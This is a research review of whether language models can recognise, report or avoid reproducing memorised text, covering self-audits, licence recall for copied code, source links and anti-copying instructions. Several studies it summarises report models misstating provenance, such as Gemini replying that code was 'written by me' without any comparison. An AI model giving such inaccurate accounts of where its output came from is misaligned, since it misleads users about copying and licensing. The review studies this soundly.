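In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use their memory of specific texts. They invented up to 64,000 diarists and gave each between one and eight short diary entries. They fine-tuned models on the entries, each as a separate document, and then asked for all of one diarist's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, word for word, and no extra ones.

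Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing more. Larger models increasingly produced the right number, although one family, Flan-T5, needed more training data before it improved. Answers were no less accurate when there were more entries to recall. The test diarists' full lists had never appeared in training, so the models must have used separately learned entries to determine when to stop. This is good evidence that how much a model has memorised can control how much it outputs.

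However, the models had been trained on the complete answers for 90% of the diarists. An ordinary chatbot has had no such training. Stopping at the end of a diary is also different from recognising that a paragraph in an essay comes from someone else's book.

A baseline in *Neural Breadcrumbs* tests reporting more directly. Makhija and colleagues retested MIA-Tuner, the yes-or-no training method, on texts that don't differ in date. With Pythia 1B, the method's AUC was 0.98 on WikiMIA but 0.51, no better than guessing, on the better-matched Wikipedia passages. If memTrace does find a trace of training in those passages, the model did not learn to report it.

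### Predicting and judging its own answers

Other experiments test models' self-knowledge in general, without using memorised text. They are relevant here because a model would need some of the same abilities to recognise a copy, such as using an internal signal or anticipating its own output.

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to predict simple features of their own answers, such as the second character, without producing the answer first. To test whether a model had special access to itself, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers, while Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. After further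 training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions partly changed too, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

The ability was limited. Before the extra training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After it, they still failed at questions about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user challenged its answer (74.5% against 76.5%). Copied passages are often long, so models may also struggle to predict whether they are about to recite one.

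*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models can monitor and control their own thinking (metacognition) by observing how they played two games adapted from research on animals, rather than by asking them about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. A model that can sense and use its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

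Many models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the link between a model's decisions and whether it had answered the same questions correctly before, after removing the effect of visible clues such as topic and length. The highest value for any of the 17 models was 0.3, where 1 is a perfect link. The highest value rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of its correctness. Visible clues often had as much influence and could mislead the models. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, and only on two of the four question sets.

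The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question that it has answered before, and the prompt tells it that its answer was wrong without showing what the answer was. To succeed, it must work out what it would say and then say something else. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said that the response had been lost:

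score = (change rate when told it was wrong − change rate when told it was lost) ÷ (1 − change rate when told it was lost)

If a model changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it would score 0.5. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. This game is more like being told not to copy than the other one is, although the model only has to avoid a short answer, not a page of text. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones generally did better in both games, so current models may score higher.

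### Introspection or clues in the prompt

A model can appear to report its internal state when it is only responding to the words in its input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two types of experiment with this possibility in mind.

In the first type, researchers measure a model's activations as it reads sentences and turn the measurements into labels. They show the model some sentences with their labels, then ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels just as well without access to the model's later layers. In one case, the labels recorded how strongly a model held to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own labels correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the representations of two names from the question, before the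 model had processed them in context, was right 57% of the time. In another experiment, the labels matched a judgement about whether an action was ethical. When Singh and colleagues replaced them with labels that also came from the activations but had no connection to ethics, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

The second type of experiment was one that Anthropic's Jack Lindsey had run on Claude models. Researchers add a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as "dogs", and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could often detect the injection. But they also often reported an injected thought when Singh and colleagues left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. When the models could choose between a change to the prompt, a change to their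 activations and no change, they could not reliably tell the first two apart. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, so the result does not settle what those models were doing.

The criticism applies less directly to *Looking Inward*, which did compare each model with an outsider. Singh and colleagues accept that its models had some privileged access, but point out that extra training may have created the ability rather than revealed it.

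A model can label the Gettysburg Address as a famous speech from its wording, as a person would, without detecting anything about its own memory. A fair test would show the same passages to two models trained identically, except that only one had seen the passages often enough to memorise them. If only that model reported recognising them, the wording could not explain the difference. Banaei and colleagues built a similar pair of models for their membership tests, but most of the documents they added to the training data appeared only once.

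### Memorised solutions and overconfidence

A model that has memorised the solution to one problem, and mistakes recall for reasoning, may wrongly conclude that it could solve others like it. Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue in *Mirage of Mastery* that this happens often. They asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were sure they could solve, and then to confirm that they could. They used software to replace technical terms with others from the same field, translate the instructions into German, Spanish or French, change the numbers by about 15% and reorder lists. The models then had to solve each altered problem or declare it beyond their abilities.

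GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each labelled 79% of the altered problems infeasible, compared with 58% for Mistral Large and 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' original confidence came largely from memorised solutions.

The results show that the models' judgements were unstable, but the link to memorisation is an inference. Kale and Nadadur did not check whether the original problems or their solutions were in the training data, or whether the models could reproduce them. Some of the alterations may also have spoiled the problems. If software changes every angle in a triangle, the angles may no longer add up to 180 degrees, which makes "infeasible" the right answer. They checked only a tenth of the problems by hand. Because they kept only problems that the models had called solvable, every changed judgement counted as evidence of memorisation, whatever its cause.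 A more convincing experiment would start with problems whose solutions a model has been shown to reproduce, add equally hard ones that were not in its training data, and compare how confident the model is about new variants of each.

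## Asking a model to check its output for copying

A writer who has just received a paragraph from a chatbot may ask it whether any of the paragraph is copied. This is a *self-audit*. If a passage is copied, the model has to do four things to answer correctly:

1. Recognise that the passage might come from an existing work.
2. Find that work, by recalling it or by searching for it.
3. Compare the passage with the work.
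4. Report the result.

Suppose the chatbot has written a paragraph about a lighthouse that includes the sentence about the lamp on Harrow Skerry, from the hypothetical story. Nothing in the conversation distinguishes that sentence from the ones around it. The model would have to detect from internal signals that it had recited the sentence, and there is little evidence that models can use such signals when they answer questions. To name the source, it would also need to know the story's title and author, and a model can memorise a sentence without learning where it came from. Without a copy of the story, it can only compare the sentence with its own reconstruction of the original, which may be wrong. Its answer may depend more on chat training or the system prompt than on any comparison.

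A search tool helps most with finding the source of a sentence and comparing the two. Once the model has opened the right page, it has both texts in its context. The tool doesn't help if the model never searches for the sentence or if the story isn't online.

### How much the source helps

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how much difference the source makes. They took 480 research papers and had GPT-4o turn each into a plagiarised research proposal, paraphrased to avoid detection. They then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect the plagiarism in three conditions:

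| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were good at comparing two documents and much worse at finding the second one. A rough calculation separates the two steps:

share detected with search ≈ share of sources found × share of matches spotted when the source is supplied

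By this estimate, the search found the source for about 58% of proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers had found all the source papers through Semantic Scholar. But both models date from 2024, and current models can search for much longer, so the results with search are probably out of date.

The test has no original proposals, so it can't measure false alarms. A model that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's lead when it had only the proposal is also hard to interpret. Gupta and Pruthi think it did better because it had written the plagiarised versions, but it may have been better at recalling the papers or more likely to name one.

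### Why a second answer adds little

A user who doubts a model's answer that a paragraph is original may ask again or paste the paragraph into a new chat. Getting the same answer is weak evidence of originality, because both answers come from the same weights. Repeated checks catch many more copied passages only when their errors are independent.

GPT-4o missed 67.3% of the plagiarised proposals when it had no other information. Five independent checks with that miss rate would all miss the same proposal in only 14% of plagiarised cases. But if GPT-4o missed a proposal because it couldn't connect it with any paper, it would probably miss that proposal the next four times too, and the combined miss rate would stay near 67%.

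Another drawback of asking again in the same chat is that the model has already called the paragraph original. A new chat avoids this, but the model may still favour its own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own text from other text, and that this ability correlated with a preference for their own responses. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition and concluded that models just picked whichever answer seemed best. Neither result shows how large the bias would be in a check for copying.

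A model from another company gives a more independent opinion, but not a fully independent one. Cooper and colleagues found that several companies' models had memorised the same passages, and models trained on similar data probably also fail to recognise many of the same sources. A text search is a better second check because its mistakes depend on what is in the index, not on what a model can recall.

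### Naming the licence of copied code

Self-audits are easiest to study with computer code, because so much code is public under open-source licences that state the conditions for reuse. *Permissive* licences such as Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, as long as the user keeps the required notices. *Copyleft* licences such as the GPL also require software built on the code to carry the same licence. A company that unknowingly puts GPL code from a chatbot into its product may therefore breach the licence.

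Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested whether 14 models could name the licence of code they had closely copied. They first needed a way to tell copying from coincidence, since two programmers can easily write the same short function. They borrowed the legal idea of *striking similarity*, which means a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. Their rule counts a generated function as a copy when all of these hold:

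- The original function's body is longer than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths the program can take through it, is above 3.
- At least one of three measures of text similarity is above 0.6, where 1 is identical.
- At least one comment (a note for human readers) is the same in both.

Researchers checked the rule with two models whose training data is public. Together, the models produced 30,000 completions of functions from that data and 30,000 of functions from outside it. The rule flagged 57 completions of functions from the training data and none of the others. Five developers and three lawyers then reviewed 33 of the flagged pairs, and on average each judged that 32 could not be independent work. A flag is therefore good evidence of copying, but the rule probably misses many copies.

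Similarity in code needs cautious interpretation because the programming language dictates much of what programmers write. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, list 47 Python patterns in which one piece of code largely determines a later one, such as an opening bracket that needs a closing one. They excluded the predictable tokens from a test of whether code was in a model's training data, and report an average AUC improvement of 15.4% over earlier methods. However, the code from outside the training data was all newer than the code from inside it, so publication dates may account for part of the score.

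The LiCoEval benchmark contains 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files with a licence notice. The model sees what comes before the function's body, including its name and description, and writes the body. If the result meets the rule for striking similarity, the researchers ask the model for the licence. They have already found the copy and its source, so this tests only whether the model can recall the licence. These are the results for six of the models:

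| Model | Close copies | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 95% of 20 | no copies |

GPT-4o's score on permissive code is no evidence that it remembered which licence belonged to which code. Apache 2.0 covers about 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would get roughly 84% of those right and every copyleft licence wrong. That is almost exactly GPT-4o's result. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was guessing, because the functions it copied may have had a different mix of licences.

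Copyleft code is a better test, because a model that always names the most common licence will be wrong. The 14 models produced 25 close copies of copyleft code in total and named the right licence for two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both correct answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions that code is copyleft, but models that default to the most common licence would produce the same result without a filter.

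The correct answers about licences might not come from memory. Xu and colleagues say the prompt included the comments at the top of the file, which is also where they found the licence. They presumably removed the licence notice first, since a model could otherwise read it there, but they don't mention doing so in their description of the prompt.

Models may have trouble learning which licence applies to a piece of code because the licence notice is usually at the top of the file, often far from the function that a model later reproduces. Xu and colleagues suggest putting licence information *after* the code in training data, because a model learns to predict later text from earlier text. They did not test this idea.

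### Links from Gemini and Bing Copilot

Some assistants can search the web and give links alongside their code. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) checked whether the links from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Copilot led to code similar to what the assistants had written. They used 278 combinations of a task and a programming language, such as parsing command-line arguments in Python. Every task had at least one known solution on the web.

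Bing Copilot gave links without a separate request, but Gemini needed a follow-up question for 140 of the 278 tasks. When the researchers asked Gemini for "the sources", it often gave replies such as "The code snippet I provided is written by me". Asking where to find more information about the code worked better. In the reply about authorship, Gemini reported on its own output with no sign that it had compared the code with anything.

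The researchers left out code so simple that two people might easily write it the same way. Two people then checked each of the remaining 1,520 links. Adding up their results across six programming languages gives:

| | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one link to closely matching code | 115 of 175 (66%) | 11 of 173 (6%) |
| Links that led to closely matching code | 213 of 1,006 (21%) | 14 of 514 (3%) |

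The study's abstract reports a much higher figure for Gemini, 28%, but the detailed results don't support it. Even Bing Copilot's links were mostly unhelpful as sources, and at least 49 led to Getty Images, a stock photo agency. A developer would have had to open about five links to find one with matching code.

In a smaller test of 30 tasks per assistant, the researchers asked each assistant which of the links had the code most similar to what it had written. None of the links that Bing Copilot chose contained a match, and only four of Gemini's did. An assistant could therefore list the right page and still fail to pick it out.

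A matching web page isn't necessarily where the model learned the code, and the assistants appear to find links only after writing the code. Occasionally there is stronger evidence of the source. In one case, Bing Copilot's code contained a web address from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and one of its links led to an identical program on that site. But 28 of the pages that Bing Copilot found, mostly tutorials, had changed since the last update to its model, so some of their code could have come from a chatbot.

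### Leaving the comparison to other software

If models are bad at judging their own links, separate software can do the comparison. In *CodeGenLink*, Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that works this way. A language model searches the web for pages related to the generated code. Ordinary software then extracts the code from each page, measures how much of the generated code matches it, and discards links that score below a threshold set by the user. The extension then looks for a licence on the page or in the code's repository.

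The researchers tried it on 201 programming tasks from two collections. For 101 tasks, the search returned 278 links, of which human reviewers judged 29 highly relevant to the generated code. For the other 100 tasks, it returned 263 links, of which 14 were highly relevant. Filtering removed most of the less relevant links. With a threshold requiring at least half of the generated code to match, 88% of the links shown for one collection and 90% for the other were correct. With a threshold of 80%, all of them were correct. Measuring similarity by shared vocabulary worked less well, with 58% to 81% of links correct on the first collection, depending on the threshold.

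The licences the extension reported were also mostly right. It gave a wrong licence for 6 of 109 links in the first collection and 11 of 131 in the second, or about 7% overall, often because it picked up the licence of a web page's text instead of the code's. It found no licence for more than half of all the links.

These error rates cover only the results that the extension shows. Bifolco and colleagues did not measure how many sources it missed, because nobody has a complete list of where generated code comes from. An empty result may mean that the code is original or that the search failed to find its source.

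A developer who publishes the training data makes a more thorough search possible. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built one for The Stack v2, the code collection used to train the model StarCoder2:

1. A small model converts each program into a list of 1,024 numbers, arranged so that similar programs get similar lists.
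2. A database finds the 100 programs closest to the code under test.
3. A plagiarism-detection method called Winnowing compares those 100 more closely. It removes spaces and comments, cuts the code into overlapping strings of five characters, turns each string into a number, and keeps a selection of the numbers as a fingerprint. Programs that share long stretches of code share parts of their fingerprints.

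In a test on 100,000 programs, with some variable names changed, the system ranked the right source about as well as Winnowing alone for 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. It also scales to far larger collections. But the test fragments came from known programs, and a model's own output may be harder to trace.

### Auditing a claim that an idea is new

A model can take a method from a paper without using any of its wording, so searching for matching strings finds nothing. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that when the training data is hidden, users can't reliably tell whether a passage combines many sources or paraphrases one. To answer a user who asks, the model would need to recall a whole field's published ideas as well as individual texts.

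Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in language technology to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents. They generated 36 of these with a system from an earlier study by Si and colleagues, which has Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate hundreds of ideas and develop the best ones into proposals. The other 14 were examples that AI researchers had published to show off their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method corresponds point by point to one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

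When a document scored 4 or 5, the researchers emailed the apparent sources' authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. Of the 50 documents, 12 (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, including 5 of the 14 showcase documents. The researchers could not reach the source authors for another six.

One of those proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues step by step. It called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in the earlier study had rated this proposal without noticing the source, probably because they were judging its novelty and feasibility and not looking for plagiarism.

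The system that produced the 36 new proposals already checked its own output for copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, picked the 10 most similar papers, and compared each with its own proposal. This check rejects only about 1% of proposals. Of the 36 that passed it and went to the experts, 7 (19%) had confirmed scores of 4 or 5. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the experts reviewed only a small selection of the proposals, but the check missed copying that the experts found.

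Other automated checks did no better. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, found none of the sources that the experts had identified. OpenScholar, a research assistant that searches 45 million papers, listed the true source in only one case. Both also missed all 36 deliberately plagiarised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. In a few informal trials, asking models to cite their sources as they wrote didn't solve the problem either, because they mostly cited well-known papers.

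The 24% figure may be too high or too low. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism, which could bias them towards finding it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by two points or more. But experts with limited time will have missed some sources. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether AI-written ones borrow more. A copied method may also have come from the prompt rather than the model's memory, because the system starts by retrieving relevant papers and giving them to Claude.

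### The CRISPR-like enzyme dispute

A search of published papers cannot find an unpublished source. This problem came up in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. As of early October, the new system's function was unknown.

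*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them, according to The Irish Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

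These statements come from Mestre and Anthropic, not from Claude. Claude's account would be weak evidence about copying, because a model can't look up whether a particular conversation was in its training data. Similarity alone wouldn't show copying either, since two teams searching the same public databases could find the same system independently. Better evidence would be Anthropic's records of what it trained Claude on and what its staff told the agents, along with the dates when the Copenhagen team shared its results.

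### An experiment nobody seems to have done

No one appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that asks a model to mark the copied passages in its own output and then scores those marks against a corpus. One of the nearest studies, *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025), tests whether models can identify AI-written text, but such text may be copied or original. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. It proposes a way for people or models to label which ingredients and steps in a generated recipe are memorised and which are new, but it aims to measure copying in recipes, not how well models detect their own copying.

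The missing experiment would be practical with an OLMo model, since *OLMoTrace* can find word-for-word matches with the training data. Researchers could have the model write essays and code, ask it to mark anything copied, and calculate two figures:

share of copying caught = copied words that the model marked ÷ all copied words

share of marks that are right = copied words that the model marked ÷ all words that the model marked

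As in *Looking Inward*, they should also compare the model with an outsider, which could be a different model or a human reader.

The second figure could be low even for a model that catches most copies, because copying is uncommon in ordinary output. Suppose a model closely copies 2% of the functions it writes, about the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiCoEval. Suppose also that it flags 90% of its copies and wrongly flags 5% of its original functions. Out of 1,000 functions, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, so almost three out of four warnings would be false.

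## Instructing a language model not to reproduce text

A user can ask a model in advance not to copy text, and a developer can put the same request in the system prompt. To obey, the model has to stop a copy that it has only begun to write, without the finished paragraph it could examine in a self-audit.

### Catching a copy in time

An instruction not to reproduce text is extra text in the model's context. It works only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and it doesn't remove anything from the weights.

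An instruction not to reproduce text is easiest to follow when the user names a work. If someone asks for the lyrics of a particular song, the title alone is enough to trigger a refusal, so the model doesn't have to compare its output with existing text.

It is much harder when nobody has named a work. Suppose a user asks for a paragraph about a lighthouse, and the model has memorised the hypothetical sentence about the lamp on Harrow Skerry. "The lamp on" could begin any number of sentences, so at that point there is nothing to avoid. After "The lamp on Harrow Skerry burns green for the drowned", the match is unmistakable, but the model has already written most of the sentence and gives the rest a probability close to 1. To obey, it would have to:

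1. Detect that its last few words match an existing text.
2. Give some other continuation a higher probability.
3. Keep away from the original in the words that follow.

An ordinary chat model can't change a token after generating it. A model that drafts its answer in hidden reasoning could revise the draft before the user sees it, but it would still have to recognise copied text, and there is little evidence that models can do that reliably.

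### Copying in answers to ordinary requests

To find out whether an instruction reduces copying, researchers first need to know how much a model copies without one. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,696 prompts for 15 everyday writing tasks, such as travel blog posts, film reviews and tutorials. None was designed to extract training data. The researchers gave the prompts to models from 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then checked the answers for matches in 10 terabytes of public web text.

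Researchers counted every string of at least 50 characters (eight or nine words) that appeared word for word in the web text, and discounted anything the model could have taken from the prompt. The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations with older chatbots.

The models' expository writing, such as tutorials, overlapped with text on the web three to ten times as much as their creative writing did, and their encyclopaedia articles averaged over 27% overlap. Memorization explains part of the overlap, which was almost twice as high in news stories about events from before the models' training cutoffs as in stories about later events.

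Fifty characters is a low threshold, though, so a match can be a phrase anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Another match, "they had to be very careful not to let the German", appears on only a handful of web pages.

People use stock phrases too, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing. They used 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training cutoffs. The median overlap rate for people was zero on all three tasks, while for some models it was as high as 7.5%. The mean for human film reviews was over 7% because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 were copied from older IMDb reviews and 21 from reviews on other sites.

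Very long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, from Claude 3 Opus, and 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server, from Claude 3 Haiku.

The web text is only a stand-in for training data that the companies keep private. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, and searched their actual training data. The longest matching string in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompts were ordinary sentences, and 25 to 32 when they were the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models mostly copied about as much as with those openings, or more, but the copied text was largely licences,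 code and templates. These were base models without chat training, and the researchers didn't test any instruction against copying.

### Telling the models to be original

Aerni and colleagues then repeated part of their experiment with two system prompts. The first was a general assistant prompt adapted from Anthropic's for Claude 3 Opus, and it didn't mention originality. In the second, they told the model to produce content "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet". They added that someone searching online for a few words of the answer should find no match.

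The originality prompt worked best on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, whose average overlap rate fell from about 16% to about 6%. The rate fell by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The researchers filtered out refusals before measuring, so refusals don't explain these drops. The general prompt also lowered the rate slightly, so a change of style can reduce overlap even when the prompt doesn't ask for originality.

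The general prompt had almost no effect on the copying of strings longer than about 100 characters. The originality prompt shortened the longest copies, but with either prompt the models still sometimes reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters, which is more than 100 words.

To save money, the researchers left out the Reddit prompts and the film and book reviews. That left 220 of the 3,696 prompts, too few to show much about any one model's rarest copies. Leaving these out also removed every task with a human baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the instructed models copied as little as people do.

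### Why long copies survive a lower average

Most of the average overlap rate comes from short matches, such as stock phrases. Suppose 1,000 answers of 2,000 characters each have an average overlap rate of 16%, and one of them contains a 650-character copy. That copy adds about 0.03 percentage points to the average. An instruction could cut the average by more than half by removing most of the stock phrases, without removing the long copy.

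Long copies are also harder to prevent, because the model gives nearly every token in them a probability close to 1. Suppose, hypothetically, that an instruction triples the chance that a model departs from the source at each token. The effect depends on how well the model has memorised the passage:

| | Chance of following the source at each token | Chance of copying 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Partly memorised, no instruction | 95% | 7.7% |
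| Partly memorised, with instruction | 85% | 0.03% |
| Strongly memorised, no instruction | 99.9% | 95% |
| Strongly memorised, with instruction | 99.7% | 86% |

The same nudge almost eliminates copies of the partly memorised passage but hardly affects the strongly memorised one. Nobody has shown that real instructions work exactly like this, but the pattern fits Aerni and colleagues' findings. To stop the remaining copies, a developer needs something stronger, such as the MemFree filter or the extra training in *ParaPO* (2025).

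### CopyBench and CoTaEval

Two other studies from 2024 tested instructions on text that the models were likely to copy, and their results seem to conflict on whether instructions work.

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) told models to be "a responsible agent" that "should not copy content from copyright-protected works in any form" or break copyright law. To measure literal copying, they gave each model 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared its continuation with the novel's next 50 words. They also measured *non-literal copying*, in which a model reuses a plot or characters in new words. They gave each model the opening of a story based on one of 118 novels, asked for an original continuation, and counted how many of the novel's main events and characters appeared in the continuation. They also asked factual questions about the books to check whether the instruction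 had made the models less useful.

These are the results without and with the instruction:

| Model | Near-exact copies | Stories with many of the same events | Stories with several of the same characters | Score on factual questions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.5% | 2.0% → 2.0% | 20.9 → 19.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% → 2.6% | 4.0% → 4.7% | 10.3% → 11.5% | 30.1 → 29.9 |
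| Llama 2 70B, Tülu version | 1.0% → 0.7% | 2.8% → 2.0% | 4.6% → 3.3% | 28.3 → 28.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% → 11.0% | 6.9% → 5.9% | 15.6% → 15.0% | 40.0 → 39.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that instructing a model not to reproduce text made no significant difference. They suspect that models never learn to tell whether their output comes from a copyrighted work.

That may be right, but the test made it hard for the instruction to work. Three of the four models were base models, not trained to follow instructions. The prompts also asked the models to continue the passage and included four worked examples, so the models received conflicting directions. The Tülu version was the only one with chat training, and its copying fell by more than a quarter on all three measures. The numbers for near-exact copies were small, though, falling from about 23 to 17 out of 2,274.

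Some of the copying may not have broken the instruction, because the test may have included passages that are out of copyright. Chen and colleagues print five examples of model output beside the original text, and three of the originals come from *Moby-Dick*, *Oliver Twist* and *Anne of Green Gables*, all long out of copyright in the United States.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a clearer effect in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. They tested chat models, mainly Meta's Llama 2, on their benchmark, CoTaEval. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on news articles to make sure it had memorised them, then gave it the start of an article to continue. In a separate test, they put a whole article or book passage in the prompt, as a search tool might, and checked whether the model copied it.

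They tried six instructions. They wrote three themselves, including a plain "please do not generate the copyrighted content" and a warning against "verbatim reiteration of the information put in your context". The other three came from commercial products. One, from GitHub Copilot, told the model to decline requests for copyrighted text and offer something like a summary instead. For the Llama models, they report results only for the most effective instruction, which came from Microsoft's Bing Chat and told the model not to "reply with content that violates copyrights for books, news articles, or song lyrics". Choosing the best instruction after seeing the results probably makes instructions look somewhat more effective than they are.

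CoTaEval's main score is a *win rate*, how often one method produces output less similar to the original than another method picked at random. With the memorised articles, the instruction raised the win rate from 19.6% to 54.1%. When the article was in the prompt, it rose from 25.4% to 59.1% for the small Llama model but only from 15.9% to 28.4% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The Bing instruction had no effect on Databricks' DBRX, while the wording Databricks had written for that model helped a little. A win rate depends on which other methods are in the comparison, so these figures don't measure how often a model copied and can't be compared with those from CopyBench.

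The instruction also lowered the fine-tuned model's score on factual questions about the memorised articles from 40.5 to 33.4 out of 100, and lowered it about as much for other news articles. Facts are not copyrightable, so this loss has no legal benefit. When the article was in the prompt, the instruction hardly changed the score.

Two examples from the study help explain the uneven results. In one, the fine-tuned model copied 123 consecutive words of an article about the death of the baseball player Nick Adenhart, but apologised and declined when given the instruction. In the other, the model copied 154 words from an article in its prompt, and the instruction didn't change its output. Wei and colleagues point to research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that doesn't begin with a refusal will probably copy as if it had no instruction.

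This may also be why CopyBench found so little effect, since base models have not learned to refuse at the outset as chat models can. Neither study gives much reason to think that a model can notice partway through that it is copying and stop.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated these experiments on memorised text with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), concerns pictures that models find rather than text they remember. It gave 11 models, most released in 2025, commercial tasks such as choosing a photograph for a web page. Half of the photographs were in the public domain and half were copyrighted, and each photograph's file information included a notice of its status.

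When copyright was not mentioned, the models chose copyrighted photographs about as often as people did. A reminder to respect intellectual property made the models choose them less often, but still substantially more often than people given the same reminder. The models could have complied by checking the file information for a copyright notice and acting on it. Memorised text comes with no such notice, so an instruction not to copy it should be harder to follow.

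*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) tested models that accept images as well as text and found that adding a copyright notice to the material in the prompt had only a limited effect.

### Claude Fable 5.1's rules on lyrics, poems and books

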